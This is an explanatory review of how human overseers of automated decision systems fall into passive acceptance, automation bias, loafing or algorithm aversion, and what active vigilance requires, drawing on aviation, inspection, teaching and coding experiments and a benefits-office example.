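# Passive acceptance and active vigilance in human oversight of automated decisions

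## The overseer's task and the scale from loafing to opposition

In human oversight of automated decisions, a machine proposes or makes a decision and a person, the overseer, can accept, change or reject it. Pilots oversee flight computers, radiologists oversee software that reads mammograms, and officials oversee systems that screen welfare claims. Oversight depends on the overseer noticing when the machine has gone wrong. Psychologists were testing whether pilots do so by the early 1990s, and researchers in medicine, law, computer science and public administration have since studied the same problem. They use several overlapping terms for people who accept outputs with little or no checking, and several more for people who refuse to use them. A scale from 2022 orders the main responses from loafing through vigilance to opposition.

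### A proposal to stop a payment

In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer has a queue of housing-benefit claims to clear. Overnight, a computer system compared what claimants declared with payroll records and generated a proposal to stop one man's payment because of undeclared wages. The officer's screen shows the proposal, a one-line reason and two buttons, accept and reject. The officer can open the man's file with one click.

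The overseer can accept the proposal without opening the file. She can also open it, compare the payroll entry with the claimant's declaration, find that the wages are real and current, and then accept. If she instead finds a letter from a former employer showing that the money was back pay from a job that ended last year, which does not count as income under the office's rules, she overrides the proposal. An override is any decision she makes that differs from the system's output. She can also reject the proposal without opening the file, perhaps because last month's proposals were poor or because she thinks no computer should stop anyone's rent payments.

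If the office's log holds only the button she pressed, her manager cannot tell from it whether she ever saw the letter.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

Whatever she does, the proposal was either right or wrong, and that makes four outcomes.

| | She accepts | She overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | The payment stops, correctly | The payment continues to someone with no claim to it |
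| **The system is wrong** | An entitled man loses his payment | The payment continues, correctly |

Good outcomes are poor evidence that an overseer is checking well. Suppose that 95 of every 100 proposals are right. An officer who accepts all of them unread gets 95 cases right, and one who rejects all of them unread gets five. An officer who opens every file, catches four of the five bad proposals and mistakenly overrides two of the good ones gets 97, only two more than the officer who accepts everything.

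The comparison changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose wrongly stopping a payment does 20 times the harm of wrongly continuing one, since a family may lose its home while the office can usually recover an overpayment. Accepting everything then does 100 units of harm per hundred cases, rejecting everything does 95, and the careful colleague does 22. If the system is right with probability *p*, accepting everything and rejecting everything do equal harm when a wrongful acceptance is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as a wrongful override. At 95 per cent accuracy that ratio is 19, so even with a fairly accurate system, rejecting everything does less harm than accepting everything if a wrongful acceptance is more than 19 times as bad.

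Researchers divide the error of following a wrong system into two kinds. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace the division to a 1998 study of airline pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. One kind, the error of commission, occurs when the user acts on an incorrect automated cue despite having other information available that might contradict it. In an earlier experiment by Mosier's team, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 per cent of them complied. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

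An error of omission occurs when the user fails to act because the system gave no prompt, even though other evidence showed that action was needed. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who misses a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

The benefits officer can make both errors. She makes the first if she stops the man's payment when the employer's letter is in his file. She makes the second if the system flags nothing on the next claim and she moves on, missing a notice in the file of a new baby that entitles the family to more. In the table, the absence of a flag also counts as an output, which she has accepted.

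Neither term covers the opposite mistake, in which the overseer overrides a system that was right. Jovchevski and colleagues note that, among the studies they reviewed that explain automation bias by excessive trust, only a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley addresses this mistake. Parasuraman and Riley called it "disuse", in which people leave a superior system unused because they underestimate its reliability.

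### The vocabulary of accepting and refusing

Passive acceptance means accepting an output without checking it. The term covers three narrower ones, which authors often use as if they meant the same thing.

Algorithmic loafing is putting in less effort because one believes the machine is doing the work. The term adapts "social loafing", psychologists' name for people's tendency to put in less effort when they work in a group. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, apply it to people who mindlessly follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyze them. Complacency is monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Diagnosing it requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. An officer who opens one file in fifty is complacent if the system errs in one case in five,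 but probably sensible if it errs once in ten thousand and the sums are small.

Automation bias is relying on a system's output, or on the absence of any output, instead of other available evidence. If the employer's letter is still in the post when the officer accepts the proposal, she makes a mistake but shows no automation bias, because nothing available to her contradicted the system. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors resulting from an unreasonable workload imposed by an employer can also fall outside the concept. They apply this to reports that Israeli military analysts approved targets generated by an AI system called Lavender after only a few seconds each. They argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, the deaths that followed from errors should be attributed to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than to automation bias.

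They also separate a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the user never consults the contrary evidence, an omission they regard as close to complacency and as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the user knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The officer shows the strong form when she reads the letter, sees that it contradicts the proposal and still stops the payment because she thinks the computer must have information she lacks. She fits only loosely under passive acceptance, since she did look at the evidence.

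Algorithm aversion, on the other side of the scale, is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better. The literature review in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* reports that some scholars use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option available, while others include any fundamental disapproval of an algorithm that may be superior. The officer who rejects proposals unread is averse by either definition if her manager has shown her figures proving that the system outperforms the staff. If nobody has told her how accurate it is, she does not meet the stricter definition and might fairly be called cautious. Opposition is the extreme form of aversion, in which the overseer rejects outputs whatever their quality.

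Active vigilance lies between these. It means checking outputs against other evidence, with more effort where errors are more likely or more serious. If the system is nearly always right about ordinary payroll cases and often wrong about the self-employed, a vigilant officer can skim the former and read the latter with care. Her reliance is then also well calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. Calibration concerns reliance, which is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) takes this distinction from a 2004 paper by Lee and See. The distinction matters in a benefits office, where an officer may thoroughly distrust the system and still press accept because 200 cases are waiting.

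Selective adherence, which means following algorithmic advice more readily when it matches one's own beliefs or stereotypes, has no fixed place between acceptance and refusal. An officer who suspects young men of cheating might accept every proposal to stop a young man's payment but look closely whenever the system names a pensioner. Her average acceptance rate over a month could still look reasonable.

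### How three authors built the scale

In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) place overseers' main responses on a scale from loafing (extreme automation complacency or bias) to opposition (extreme algorithm aversion or distrust). They call the ideal midpoint "algorithmic vigilance".

They arrived at this scale by reviewing the literature on teams of humans and machines, with the stated aim of bringing scattered research into a common framework. They did not write questionnaire items, recruit a sample or assign scores. The scale is only an ordering, so nobody can yet use it to say that one officer is more vigilant than another, or at what point a relaxed officer becomes a loafing one. Validation would be needed only if someone turned the ordering into an instrument, such as a questionnaire, and would mean gathering evidence that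 the instrument measures what it is said to measure.

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* had already described automation bias and algorithm aversion in 2020 as errors that push trust in opposite directions. Zerilli and colleagues added a named middle position for overseers to aim at. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a later review of research on human-AI collaboration, gives reason to doubt that people can stay there. It also places aversion and automation bias at the two ends of a spectrum, but it calls the spectrum unstable and describes operators who cannot judge the system properly as falling into one error or the other.

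"Loafing" has a wider meaning in the 2022 scale than in the definition above, because it includes automation bias as well as reduced effort. Bhatt and Weller used the word more narrowly a year later, in a paper they co-wrote with Inuwa-Dutse. The midpoint of the scale represents vigilance, not an equal mix of accepting and rejecting. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, a vigilant officer accepts nearly all its proposals, so her record of decisions will be much closer to the loafer's than to the opponent's. An officer who rejected half of that system's proposals would be doing her job very badly.

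### What might move an overseer toward the middle

Zerilli and colleagues ask how designers can keep people away from both ends of the scale. They think transparency may be crucial for countering aversion and promoting vigilance, but they object to treating it as a synonym for explanation. In the benefits office, an explanation would list the factors behind the proposal. Too much of this can overload people, so that they follow the system even when it is wrong, while a confusing explanation can lead them to reject it altogether. The office could also give the officer performance information, such as how many of the last 200 proposals of this type were found correct when checked, ideally updated as she works, or confidence information, such as the system's own estimate that this proposal is 70 per cent likely to be right. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that such figures, along with dynamic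 task allocation, in which cases pass between human and machine as circumstances change, may be more useful than explanations and significantly more effective in promoting vigilance.

Later evidence is more favorable to explanations than that ranking suggests. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues ran experiments with 239 people on decisions in a criminal-justice setting, under eight conditions. They showed some participants explanations, added validation by an outside human approver for some, and tried to induce loafing in others by exposing them to repeated correct decisions from the AI. The form of transparency hardly changed overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw explanations alone were better at overriding it, and those in whom the team had induced loafing did badly. The benefit of explanations is worth having even though it is confined to these cases, because an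 overseer's purpose is to catch the AI's errors. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues still hold that explanations can reinforce loafing, because a system that explains itself looks competent.

Giving people some control also helps, at least against aversion. In the three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants with money at stake chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even if only very slightly, and they performed better as a result. Letting the benefits officer adjust the date or amount of a stopped payment might help her accept a system she would otherwise refuse. There is no obvious reason why it would get a colleague who never opens the file to start reviewing cases.

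Task allocation has the strongest recent support. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used an online fact-checking experiment to work out the best division of labour between people and an AI model. The optimal policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to humans, with the AI's prediction fully disclosed. Most of the gain came from this division, and showing people the prediction on the uncertain cases added a negligible amount. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* reports a 2024 synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that humans and AI together do not on average outperform the better of the two working alone, although the effect varies with the task. This supports choosing between them case by case. But in a benefits office that followed this policy, an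 officer would never see a mistaken proposal to stop a payment if the AI was confident in it, because the policy reserves human vigilance for doubtful cases and gives up oversight of the rest.

### Which end matters more in the long run

Zerilli and colleagues think both ends of the scale harm the performance of a human-AI team, but they expect strategies against aversion to matter more in the longer term than strategies against excessive reliance. Counting errors across the four outcomes gives that prediction some support. If the system in the benefits office improves from 95 to 99.5 per cent accuracy, an officer who accepts everything unread goes from ten errors in 200 cases to one, while an officer who rejects everything goes from 190 errors to 199. Designers also cannot count on accuracy alone to cure aversion, since people tend to lose trust in an algorithm very rapidly after seeing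 it err, and more slowly in a human who makes the same errors. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* reports this finding mainly from forecasting tasks, and notes that other experiments on aversion have produced conflicting results.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, however, says automation bias is often the more dangerous of the two errors. It gives the example of a hiring algorithm biased against minorities, whose human reviewer may pass the bias on or make it worse. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as systems grow more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Modern AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably, and some of those failures are very damaging. If checking takes effort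 and almost never finds an error, a sensible employee will need a good reason to keep checking.

The disagreement comes down to how much harm the remaining errors do. Where they are modest and reversible, an office loses far more by refusing a very accurate system than by trusting it blindly, and the prediction of Zerilli and colleagues looks right. The prediction looks much weaker where a single missed error can ruin someone. Many decisions to stop a benefit are closer to the second case, particularly if the claimant has no savings and an appeal takes months.

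### Effort and trust

"Passive" and "active" describe how much effort an overseer puts in. The scale from loafing to opposition, as its ends were originally described, orders people by how far they trust the machine. Effort and trust do not always vary together, so one scale may not be enough. An officer who rejects every proposal unread does as little work as a colleague who accepts every proposal unread, but the scale puts them at opposite ends. Low trust and low effort can also occur in the same experiment. The fact-checkers whom Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

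## How passive acceptance develops

Researchers have concentrated on three reasons an overseer may stop checking. She may shift her attention from a system that rarely fails to work that needs it more. She may treat the system's output as settling the question and not look for other evidence. She may also do less because she regards the machine as a partner that has already done the job. All three can affect the same overseer on the same day, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

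### Attention moves to other work

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and proposes a single model in which each depends on where people direct their attention.

The model begins with a person's "complacency potential", meaning her readiness to rely on a system without watching it closely. This readiness is higher when the system is reliable and behaves consistently, and varies with her attitude to technology and her confidence in her own ability. It has little effect while she has time to watch everything, but starts to matter when other tasks compete for her attention or when she is tired or poorly motivated. She then looks at the automated task less often, or looks without taking much in, and gradually loses track of what the system is doing.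 This causes no harm until the system fails, when she misses a problem it did not flag or acts on a proposal she should have rejected.

If an operator checks an automated system less and nothing goes wrong, the lack of consequences encourages her to check it even less, a process that Parasuraman and Manzey compare to "learned carelessness". If she notices a failure, she becomes less willing to rely on the system and checks it more.

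Simple arithmetic suggests why officers tend to become careless. Suppose the benefits system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the officer opens a share *c* of the files, recognises every mistake in them and never hears about mistakes in the rest. She then discovers mistakes in a share *c* × *e* of all cases. If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and she opens every file, she finds a mistake in one case in 20. Once she opens only one file in ten, she finds a mistake in one case in 200, and she may conclude that the system has improved when only her own checking has changed. A claimant's successful appeal would correct that impression, but it might come months later and go to a colleague.

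In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, complacency appeared when people had manual tasks alongside the automated one. It affected both experts and novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. However, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even among people with only one task. Mental load and the difficulty of verifying that the system was right mattered more than the number of tasks. By that account, an officer who needs three databases and a phone call to check a proposal is at greater risk than one who can check it by opening a letter with a click, even if neither has anything else to do.

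Time pressure only partly explains passive acceptance. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people adopted an AI assistant's wrong answers to puzzles. In one experiment, 485 people could use the assistant, and half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit generally reduced accuracy, but participants still relied heavily on the assistant.

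Economists would add that checking the AI's work less can be a reasonable response to incentives. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can produce worse joint results. To test the model, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Ethan Mollick popularized the result in his book *Co-Intelligence*, reporting that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

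Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters with the good AI overrode it too often. If he is right, they would have done better by following it more, and the experiment is weak evidence that good AI produces passive acceptance. They might still have put in little effort, since a careless override takes no more work than a careless acceptance. The objection doesn't refute the incentive argument itself, but that argument needs better evidence than this experiment.

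### The output replaces a search for evidence

An attentive overseer may still fail to look for evidence if she treats the output as a sufficient answer. Psychologists often describe people as "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort when a shortcut is available, and an automated recommendation is a very convenient one. The absence of a warning can also serve as a shortcut. An officer whose system usually flags problems may reasonably assume that an unflagged claim is sound, but she may then miss problems the system cannot detect.

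Kathleen Mosier, whose team ran the engine-fire experiment, worked on this with the psychologist Linda Skitka through much of the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone.

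Half of the participants also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and gave instructions for handling them. Skitka's team warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Participants could therefore check the aid against the gauges and the map on the same screen.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while participants without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

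Even so, the participants with the aid did better overall, with about 89% of responses correct, compared with 84% for those without it. The aid helped them on ordinary events and hurt them on the few where it failed, so a manager who looked only at the totals would have seen an improvement. General boredom or inattention can't explain the misses, because it would have affected both groups, and only the participants with the aid missed the events where it failed in any number.

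Excessive trust does not explain the result very well either. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, both in detecting events and in its instructions. Its users followed it even though they put its accuracy lower, at about 81 or 82 per cent.

Skitka's questionnaire suggests that another cause is handing over responsibility, as in social loafing. People who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". The correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrongly followed instructions. They were also more likely to believe that the aid made their responses more accurate. Only 39 people answered, and they did so after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

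Participants who thought the aid had failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka describes this the other way round, as though those who considered the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. The correlations in her table are negative, so the contradiction seems to come from misreading them. The correlations also have a mundane explanation, since anyone who caught the aid's mistakes would remember more of them.

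A second experiment tested whether another person would help. It used 48 participants working alone and 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring while also doing two-digit multiplication. Overall, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The second crew member made no significant difference to either figure, which is less surprising given that the co-pilot was also busy with multiplication. One of several remedies Skitka tried, telling participants about the two kinds of error, reduced only the number of wrong instructions they followed.

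More recent work with teachers gives little reason to expect professionals to hold out better than these students, who were pressing buttons in a simulator. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. The work was identical, but the score was labelled as a person's for some reviewers and as AI's for others.

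Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a study of more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed an AI had given it. Only the label differed, so neither workload nor the difficulty of the case can explain this. The teachers must have inferred something from the label, perhaps that an AI would have applied the marking scheme consistently, or at least that the harsh score was not given out of spite.

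People do not always give a machine's opinion more weight than a person's. In Spatola's experiments on complex judgements, reported in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), human expertise influenced people more than algorithmic expertise did. Both kinds affected people's confidence and whether they revised their decisions. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Spatola's concern advice on complex judgements, while a score on a piece of schoolwork can look like a measurement. People may well defer to machines about measurements and to experts about judgements, but neither set of experiments tested that directly.

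People also differ in how readily they let an answer replace their own thinking. In the puzzle experiments that PsyPost describes, people who generally trusted technology more were more likely to adopt the assistant's wrong answers. Those who enjoy thinking hard and those who were better at solving unfamiliar problems rejected them more often.

### Direct answers and later errors

The form of a system's output affects how much thinking the overseer has to do. A system that recommends stopping a payment gives the officer a direct answer, while one that only shows the claimant's declaration next to the payroll record, with the differences highlighted, leaves the officer to decide what the differences mean. The direct answer is quicker to use, and relying on it does the office no harm on days when the system makes no mistakes.

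In later research comparing forms of assistance, Spatola reports that people who used systems designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation, relied on them more over time. When the system then gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

A test on the first morning would have favoured the direct answers, because the harm appeared only after people got used to them and the system then failed. An office that pilots a new system for a week and measures cases closed per hour could easily choose the version that will serve it worst a year later.

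Spatola attributes part of the effect to the workplace. He argues that under productivity targets and time pressure, repeated exposure to helpful outputs makes reliance socially and mentally rational. For example, an officer whose colleagues all clear 60 cases a day has to explain herself if she clears 40. His research also leads him to think that people in highly automated jobs gradually become less able to resist conformity and detect errors, especially where questioning the system seems to bring more trouble than benefit. This is a stronger claim than saying they stop trying. An officer who has stopped trying could start again after a warning from her manager, but one who has lost the ability would need retraining.

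### Social loafing among people

The third explanation comes from research on social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group than alone. Psychologists established in the 1970s that poor coordination does not fully explain this loss of effort. Loafing also affects mental work. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, which Skitka describes, people in groups of three thought of only 75 per cent as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when detecting brief flashes on a computer screen.

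*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) takes the main conditions for loafing from a 1993 review by Karau and Williams. People loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well, and when their input duplicates someone else's.

The last two conditions make double checks vulnerable. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, two people inspected the quality of chemical products, one after the other. When the first inspector made almost no errors, the second inspector checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. The second inspectors seem to have noticed that a second check adds little when the first is nearly perfect.

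The benefits officer comes second, after a machine that is usually right, and her office's log records her decision but not how much effort she put into it. Most of the conditions for loafing therefore seem to be present, but the early evidence that people loaf alongside machines as they do alongside colleagues was thin. In a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Those paired with a robot tended to say that they had tried less hard, but people performed equally well in every arrangement.

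### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues studied the same question in quality control. They recruited 44 students to look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards, and analysed data from 42 of the students. The images were blurred, and participants could sharpen only a small square at a time by moving the mouse over it. This let the team record how much of each board a person examined and for how long.

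One group worked alone. The other worked as a team with an industrial robot arm called Panda, which had supposedly inspected every board first and placed red marks on the defects. Participants saw the robot at work before they started and could hear it moving behind a partition. The robot did not inspect anything, but nobody expressed doubts. The red marks covered every defect in the first three blocks of 80 images, but only 19 of the 24 defects in the last block.

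People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects. People working after the robot found 3.30.

The people who worked with the robot saw less on the boards than the others did, but measures of effort were similar in both groups. On average, each group examined between 87.5 and 92 per cent of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image at the start to about 11 at the end. Participants in both groups said that they had tried hard, felt responsible for the task and done a very good job.

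Cymek and colleagues suggest that the participants kept up the physical routine of searching but put less thought into it. They cite a 2012 experiment in which people using an automated assistant looked at the information that revealed an error, but didn't notice the error and afterwards had no idea what they had looked at. In a 2007 study of experienced pilots, most scanned the display that showed the aircraft's active flight mode without realising that the mode was wrong for the situation. An officer might likewise open every file without thinking much about its contents. Her manager could learn very little about whether she had read the files from how many she opened or how long they stayed on her screen.

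The result is plausible but fragile. Forty-two people is a small sample for an average difference of less than one defect. The published significance level of 0.029 corresponds to a one-sided test, which is defensible because the team had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would have given a value slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team had also predicted that search time and area would drop, but found no drop in either.

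The cause is also uncertain. People who had watched the robot mark every defect in 240 images had good reason to expect few misses, and Cymek and colleagues accept that these participants may have become less suspicious. That would not require any loss of motivation. The red marks may also have drawn attention away from unmarked areas. To isolate loafing, an experiment would have to keep the marks and the robot's record the same and vary only whether participants thought anyone would evaluate their individual contribution.

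### A run of correct outputs

In the criminal-justice experiment by Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues, only some participants went through the run of correct AI decisions meant to induce loafing, so they could be compared with those who did not. This comparison was not possible in the circuit-board experiment, because everyone in the robot's team had been through a flawless run.

Participants induced to loaf did badly when the machine was wrong, and their decision times varied. If they had simply stopped making an effort, they would be expected to decide consistently fast. The variation fits better with the circuit-board result, where time spent was also a poor guide to attention.

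It may also matter that the participants who were better at overriding those mistakes saw explanations alone, without validation by an outside human approver. Research on human groups suggests a possible reason, which is that people feel less need to check something when someone else is checking it too. This remains a guess, because the team did not set out to test it and the study had only 239 people in eight conditions, or about 30 in each if the groups were equal.

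Calling the induced state "loafing" is also an interpretation. A run of correct outputs is evidence that the machine is good, so relying on it more afterwards is partly just learning. It becomes a fault when the reliance goes further than the evidence supports, and a short run is fairly weak evidence. A system that is wrong in one case in 20 has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of getting 20 cases in a row right. An officer who sees a perfect first morning of 20 cases could easily be working with a system that will make about ten mistakes in the next 200.

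### AI as a teammate in group work

Chatbots have since become common in office work, and researchers have asked whether people put in less effort when AI joins their team. *Idle Minds*, a 2025 conference paper, reports a series of experiments that found no uniform effect. Whether people put in less effort depended on how present the AI seemed to them and how confident they were in their own knowledge.

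Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They gave seven groups of four people a brainstorming and evaluation task on Discord, a text-chat platform, with help from a chatbot. Some participants left the work to the AI, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The researchers conclude that AI does not inherently increase social loafing. They argue that it changes the conditions that lead to loafing, such as how widely responsibility is spread and how cohesive the group is, and that whether loafing increases or decreases depends on how people perceive and use the AI.

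That conclusion is reasonable, although seven groups are far too few to rule out a moderate effect. It also concerns a different kind of work. In a brainstorming session people add their own ideas, and on a chat platform everyone can see who wrote what, so two of the conditions that encourage loafing are largely absent. An overseer's contribution is invisible while the machine is right, and she adds something only when she catches an error. A brainstorming task has no equivalent of the five unmarked defects, so the finding that people work hard with a chatbot on new ideas is little evidence of whether they would notice its mistakes.

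The damaging results in these studies come from arrangements in which the machine goes first and is nearly always right, and the person has to find what it missed. This makes it unlikely that the mere presence of AI causes loafing. However, human oversight of automated decisions is usually arranged this way.

### What recent reviews have found

Most of the experiments behind these explanations are old and used machines simpler than current AI. To find newer evidence, Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Earlier reviews had found that a general disposition to trust was the strongest personal influence on automation bias. They had also found that experience and confidence in one's own decision reduce reliance on the system, though experienced people can still rely on it too much.

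Romeo and Conti confirm some of this but argue that excessive trust and limited attention do not fully explain the newer results. They add other factors, including people's knowledge of AI, their professional expertise, how trust develops over time, the work needed to verify an output and the complexity of any explanation. Explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Some explanations, whether overly simple or very technical, increased misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. This is less encouraging than what Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues found, and it suggests that their participants' success in overriding the machine may depend on the particular explanations they saw.

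Prior beliefs also matter. People who are confident in their own judgement but understand little about AI may rely too much on a system when its output matches their view, and too little when it could correct a mistake. An officer like this would seem passive when the system's output confirmed their view of a file and stubborn when it didn't.

Romeo and Conti consider the user's own engagement the most promising place to intervene, because greater effort at verification reduced complacency about wrong recommendations. This finding fits all three explanations, so it does not help much in choosing between them. They also treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable for simplicity, which makes it harder to tell from their review whether people failed to look or looked and drew the wrong conclusion. They searched for studies of automation bias, over-reliance and cognitive bias, but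 not loafing, and excluded conference papers, so their review does little to settle whether people loaf alongside machines. The evidence on that question still consists mainly of a few small experiments. The circuit-board study has the clearest design of these and needs repeating with a larger sample.

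## What active vigilance requires

To catch a wrong output, an overseer has to notice that the case needs checking, get evidence from outside the system, compare it with the output, decide which to believe, and act on her decision. Failing at any step lets the error through. If she managed each of the five steps nine times in ten, and her lapses were independent, she would catch only about 59 per cent of errors (0.9 to the power of 5).

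### The steps and their conditions

| Step | What the overseer needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Attention, and some idea of where the system tends to err | She is bored or busy, or the case looks ordinary |
| Obtain evidence | Records from outside the system, and time to read them | She rereads the system's own reasons |
| Compare | Competence in the subject | She looks at the contradiction without recognising it |
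| Decide | A clear standard, and a motive to apply it | She defers to the system, or cannot tell what counts as an error |
| Act | Authority and a working means of override | The override has no effect, or comes too late |

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer achieves this only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She needs self-control, so that she can choose a course of action and carry it through. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she must want to do the job properly.

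An overseer mostly needs epistemic access to obtain and compare evidence, and she needs causal power to act. A stop button that does nothing gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Her intentions also matter, because a racist who oversees university admissions could have all the power, knowledge and self-control he needs and use them to override high rankings for people of colour.

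Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. They also say that an overseer lacks self-control if overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An employer who designs a job nobody could stay attentive to therefore cannot fairly put all the blame for missed errors on the person doing it. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, which depends on the context. Their list is therefore better for finding what an overseer lacks than for certifying that she has enough.

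Designers can easily overlook an overseer's need for independent evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of air traffic controllers, who can compare an AI's conflict alerts with flight strips and warnings from ground staff. The benefits officer can check the system against the employer's letter. If her screen showed only the system's summary of the file, she could not find the mistake however carefully she read it.

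### Where programmers lost the errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced how far people got through a similar series of steps. They asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality.

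Participants faced such a silent defect 71 times. They went beyond the required checks in 65 cases but examined a risk that mattered for the task in only 40. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39 per cent.

Most of the loss came from checks that did not target a specific error, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Testing would help only after the participant had considered that refunds could go wrong.

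More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants were usually confident even when they had failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place.

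They made 10 fixes in 36 cases in the first round and 18 in 35 in the second, after seeing their first results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, so the gain seems to have come from choosing checks and interpreting the results better. Either feedback or practice may have caused the improvement, and their effects can't be separated because everyone received the feedback.

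The 39 per cent is not a general detection rate, since success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) complains more broadly that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. But professionals do not obviously do better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

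### Why sustained watching is hard

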